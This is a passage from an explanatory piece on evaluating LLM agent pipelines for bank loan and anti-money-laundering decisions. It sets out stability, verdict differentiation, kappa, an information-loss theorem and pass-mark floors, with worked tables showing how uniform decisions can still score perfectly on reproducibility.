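Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the cases and 50% of the time on the other half, so its true average success rate is 70%. The table gives the standard error, the typical size of the error due to sampling.

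| Cases | Runs per case | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 | 4.8 points |
| 32 | 100 | 3.6 points |
| 320 | 5 | 1.5 points |

Testing the 32 cases 100 times each takes twice as many runs as testing 320 cases five times each, but gives a much less precise result. Extra runs reduce only the uncertainty within each case. They provide no information about applications the bank hasn't tested, and they can't correct for a set of cases that doesn't resemble its real work. With 32 cases, a difference of a few points between two vendors could easily be chance.

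### The agent that always answers alike

Even a perfectly precise agreement score can't distinguish a good loan system from one that denies everybody. Han proves this with two imaginary systems, one that always makes the right decision and one that always denies. A tester runs each system five times on every application.

The good system returns the right decision in all five runs of a case, and the other returns five denials. Modal share, pairwise agreement and unanimity depend only on whether the runs of a case match, so both systems score 1 on every case. The same is true of any measure that is calculated one case at a time and doesn't change when the decisions are renamed. Averaging over more cases still gives 1. A system that always denies will therefore clear any pass mark the bank sets for such a measure.

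The proof doesn't apply to measures that compare decisions with known right answers. If the tester knows that one applicant should get the loan and another shouldn't, those two cases are enough to catch a system that always gives the same answer, because it must get one of them wrong. When nobody knows the right answers, the tester has to compare decisions across applicants.

A defender of the single score could build that comparison into it. Researchers who compare human raters often use kappa (unrelated to Han's κ), which corrects agreement for chance:

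kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is the pairwise agreement between runs of the same case, and E is the agreement expected if the decisions were drawn at random from all the agent's decisions. Suppose A is 0.9. If the agent approves half the time and denies half the time, E is 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. If 95% of its decisions are denials, E is 0.905 and kappa is slightly below zero, so the 90% agreement is no better than chance. If the agent always denies, A and E are both 1 and the formula gives 0/0, an undefined result that should at least prompt someone to check the agent's decisions.

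Kappa is therefore a better single score than raw agreement. But it uses only today's decisions, so it can't show that the bank can no longer recover the March denial, or that the agent reached the same denial from two different incomes.

### How varied are the decisions?

Han's own check is verdict differentiation, which measures how much an agent's usual decisions vary from case to case. The tester takes the modal decision for each case and calculates the share q of cases that received each decision. The formula divides the entropy of those shares by its maximum for L permitted decisions:

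differentiation = −Σ q log₂ q / log₂ L

If the tests cover several kinds of decision, such as credit and trading, Han calculates the score for each kind and averages the results. The score is 0 if every case of a kind gets the same decision and 1 if the cases are spread evenly over all permitted decisions.

Suppose an agent denies 30 applications, refers 2 and approves none. The entropy is

−(30/32) log₂(30/32) − (2/32) log₂(2/32) = 0.087 + 0.250 = 0.337 bits

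With three permitted decisions the maximum is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, so differentiation is 0.337 / 1.585 = 0.213.

### From one agent to fifty

Han measured stability (the average modal share) and differentiation together on the 32 constructed cases, using the smaller local model without a temperature setting.

| Agents | Stability | Differentiation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.912 | 0.324 |
| 5 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
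| 10 | 0.794 | 0.367 |
| 20 | 0.869 | 0.264 |
| 30 | 0.800 | 0.286 |
| 40 | 0.875 | 0.086 |
| 50 | 0.850 | 0.086 |

As the number of agents rose from five to forty, stability improved but differentiation fell by about three-quarters. Han calls this degenerate reproducibility, because the agents agree with themselves more often while distinguishing less between cases. A bank that watched only stability would see a problem at five agents and a good recovery at forty, and would miss the loss of differentiation. Exact trace match was zero at every size, so it would not have revealed the loss either.

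With eight cases of each kind, a score of 0.086 is possible only if the pipeline decided one case differently from the other seven of its kind and made the same decision on all eight cases within each of the other three kinds. In the anti-money-laundering cases, smaller versions of the pipeline had cleared some alerts and escalated others, but the forty-agent version escalated all eight. Escalating every alert saves the bank's analysts no work, since they still have to review them all.

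Differentiation also fell with the larger local model, but its error ranges at five and forty agents overlap, so the fall could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 started much higher, at 0.749 with one agent, and lost 68% of that by forty agents. More capable models may therefore start with more differentiation and still lose most of it in a large pipeline.

### Thirty-two real applications

Han repeated the test on 32 home-equity applications from the competition data. The older credit model had denied 12 of them, referred 10 and approved 10, for a differentiation of 0.997. When Han refreshed that model, its decision changed on 23 applications, none of which were among these 32. The table gives the results for the smaller language model.

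| Temperature | Agents | Stability | Differentiation | Modal decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not set | 1 | 0.863 | 0.000 | 32 approve |
| Not set | 2 | 0.663 | 0.739 | 22 refer, 7 deny, 3 approve |
| Not set | 5 | 0.656 | 0.629 | 17 deny, 15 refer |
| Not set | 10 | 0.619 | 0.615 | 19 deny, 13 refer |
| Not set | 20 | 0.725 | 0.343 | 28 deny, 4 refer |
| Not set | 30 | 0.763 | 0.439 | 26 deny, 6 refer |
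| Not set | 40 | 0.763 | 0.343 | 28 deny, 4 refer |
| Not set | 50 | 0.744 | 0.213 | 30 deny, 2 refer |
| Zero | 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 32 approve |
| Zero | 10 | 0.981 | 0.804 | 15 deny, 15 refer, 2 approve |

The single agent at temperature zero is the clearest example of what a reproducibility score can miss. It scored perfectly on both outcome and trace, but it approved every applicant, including the 12 the credit model had denied.

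Han argues that any model that behaved like the one in this example would get the same perfect scores, and this follows from the proof. The example is therefore relevant even though a bank would be unlikely to let a three-billion-parameter model make loans. Han also points out that this system is very easy to audit because it approves every application. The bank still shouldn't let it make loan decisions, even though those decisions are perfectly verifiable.

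### Is the length of the chain to blame?

With fifty agents, the smaller local model denied 30 of the 32 applicants, and the larger one referred 30 of the 32. Han infers that the architecture seems to make a pipeline fall back on a default decision, and that the model seems to determine which default it uses.

The results don't fit that explanation well. The single agent has no chain, yet it approved everyone. Adding one agent raised differentiation from 0 to 0.739. At temperature zero, going from one agent to ten raised it from 0 to 0.804. The larger model scored 0.127 with one agent and with ten, then 0.439 with thirty and 0.213 with fifty. So a lone agent can fail to distinguish between applicants, and a longer chain sometimes distinguishes them better. The larger pipelines also have wider layers and give the agents more text to read, so even the later fall may have another cause.

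Chance could also account for much of the pattern. A pipeline that ignored the applicant and tossed a coin between denying and referring would have an average stability of 0.69 over five runs. Its modal decisions would split almost evenly across 32 applications by luck, giving a differentiation of about 0.62. Han's ten-agent pipeline scored 0.619 and 0.615 on these two measures.

Now suppose the imaginary pipeline denies at random 70% of the time. Its stability averages 0.75, and denial is the modal decision for about 27 of the 32 applications. Han's forty-agent pipeline scored 0.763 and denied 28. The fall in differentiation may therefore mean only that a pipeline that never distinguished between applicants very well became more likely to deny them. Han could check this by repeatedly shuffling the recorded decisions among the applications and recalculating the score, which would show how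 much differentiation arises by chance.

The ten-agent pipeline at temperature zero almost always repeated its decisions, so its 0.804 reflects real differences in how it treated the applications.

### The serial information-loss theorem

Han also gives a theoretical reason to expect longer chains to lose information. Mutual information, written I(C;Y), measures how many bits the decision Y reveals about the case C. It is 0 if the agent decides every case alike, and 1 bit if the case fully determines the decision and half the cases get each of two decisions. If S₁ stands for the reports of the first layer and N is the number of layers, the theorem is

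I(C;Y) ≤ η₂ × η₃ × … × η_N × I(C;S₁)

Each η is at most 1 and gives the largest share of information that can pass through its layer. If every η is 0.9, a chain of 19 layers retains at most 0.9¹⁸, or 15%, of the information in the first layer's reports.

The steady decline depends on the assumption that every η stays below some fixed number less than 1. If every η is 1, the bound doesn't shrink, however long the chain is. Han acknowledges that summarizing doesn't guarantee the assumption, because a summary may drop only details irrelevant to the case.

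At temperature zero the assumption normally fails. If an agent always writes the same text for the same input, any two inputs that produce different texts remain perfectly distinguishable, so its η is 1. With random sampling, two inputs can lead to the same text and η can be lower, but nobody has measured by how much. The ten-agent layout is also not a simple chain, because the deciding agent reads two third-layer reports directly as well as the critic's response to them, so the information in those reports need not be lost at the critic's layer.

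The measured information did not decline steadily either. For the smaller model on the constructed cases, it fell from 0.299 bits with one agent to 0.085 with forty, then rose to 0.199 with fifty. A rise doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only an upper limit. The measurements are also very noisy. With five runs per case, an agent that chose between two decisions by coin toss would appear to convey about 0.15 bits unless the estimate corrected for small samples.

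One part of the theorem needs no assumption about η. Only the first layer reads the case, so no later agent, however capable, can recover a fact the first layer left out. The bank can avoid this by giving the deciding agent the application as well as the reports.

### Varied and wrong

Verdict differentiation doesn't depend on whether the decisions are right. An agent that chose by the last digit of the application number would score close to 1. If a fault reversed every correct approval and denial, the agent's score wouldn't change. The two fifty-agent pipelines both scored 0.213, although being denied is much worse for an applicant than being referred to a person.

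The pipeline with the best score, 0.804, also reached a different decision from the credit model on at least eight of the 32 applications, since it approved only two and the model approved ten. Either could be right in those cases, and one could check which was, because the competition data record which borrowers turned out to be bad risks.

A higher score isn't always better. If 90% of a bank's applicants deserve approval, 5% referral and 5% denial, a perfect agent scores only 0.36. To interpret its agent's score, the bank would need to know roughly what mix of decisions to expect, which is easier with a purpose-built test set than with a month of ordinary applications.

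Small samples make the score unstable. The larger model's score for forty agents was 0.214 with five runs per case, but 0.414 when Han recalculated it with three. Han therefore compares different numbers of agents within one model and avoids ranking models against each other.

Verdict differentiation is still useful as an alarm. If the test cases clearly call for different decisions and the score is close to zero, something is wrong. If the score is high, the bank still has to check that the decisions are stable and that they are right.

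### Separate minimum levels

A committee can make a yes-or-no decision without calculating a single score, by setting a minimum for each measure and approving the agent only if it meets them all. Hsu and colleagues take this approach in their Agent Reliability Profile, where they keep the measures separate and call the minimums floors. An assessor checks the floors before calculating any graded results, and good results elsewhere can't make up for failing a floor.

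For an agent that reviews money-laundering alerts and recommends what to do with them, they suggest these floors:

- The agent never attempts to close a case, make a regulatory filing or contact a customer.
- It never invents a fact in a draft report.
- It recognizes when a case lies outside the area it was tested for, at a rate above a set threshold.
- Someone has verified how it handles customer data.

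They apply a similar rule to the quality of the evidence. Level 1 means that the bank describes the agent from its own documents, level 2 that the bank has tested it, and level 3 that an independent assessor has. The profile gives an evidence level for how autonomous the agent is, where it operates, what it may do, and what contains it. The headline level is the lowest of the four. If they are 3, 3, 3 and 1, the headline level is 1, whereas the average would be 2.5 and would suggest that someone had tested nearly everything.

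This doesn't fully satisfy a buyer who wants to rank agents. To compare agents, Hsu and colleagues propose that independent assessors test them in a shared environment, with hidden scenarios that change over time. A supervisor could then compare agents one measure at a time. They consider this testing the most expensive and technically demanding part of the plan, and the whole proposal is still a working draft.

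Their sample floors don't cover most of the reproducibility targets, so a bank would have to add its own. For the loan agent, the bank might require a stability of at least 0.98, a complete record of every denial, and the same income figure and checks in every run of a test case.

Someone also has to set the pass marks. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, a kappa above 0.61 counts as "substantial" agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that the scale was made for human raters in behavioural science, and calls its use as a pass mark for language-model judges a category error. A bank can instead work out how a given score would affect its customers. If it handles 50,000 applications a year, a stability of 0.98 means that about 1,000 people get a different decision from the one the agent usually gives in their case. The bank can then decide whether it is prepared to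 defend that.

Each added floor makes a sound agent more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing each of six independent tests, it has a 26% chance of failing at least one. Testing more cases reduces that risk. Lowering a floor also reduces it, but lets more bad agents through.

### Four agents with the same average

The four agents in the table are invented, and each has an average score of 0.70. "Recovery" means historical recovery by modal decision, and "process" means the current form of process equivalence. A bank that saw only the average would treat the four agents alike, although each needs a different response.

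| Stability | Recovery | Process | Differentiation | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | It gives every applicant the same decision | Withdraw its authority to decide, and test any replacement on cases that call for different decisions |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | It no longer returns most of the decisions on file | Check whether the new decisions are better, and keep the old version or full records for disputes |
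| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 | It repeats its decisions but uses different figures or checks | Find the step where the runs diverge, and fix it before the agent issues any denials |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.80 | One run in four departs from its usual decision | Tighten the settings, and send cases to a person when repeated runs disagree |
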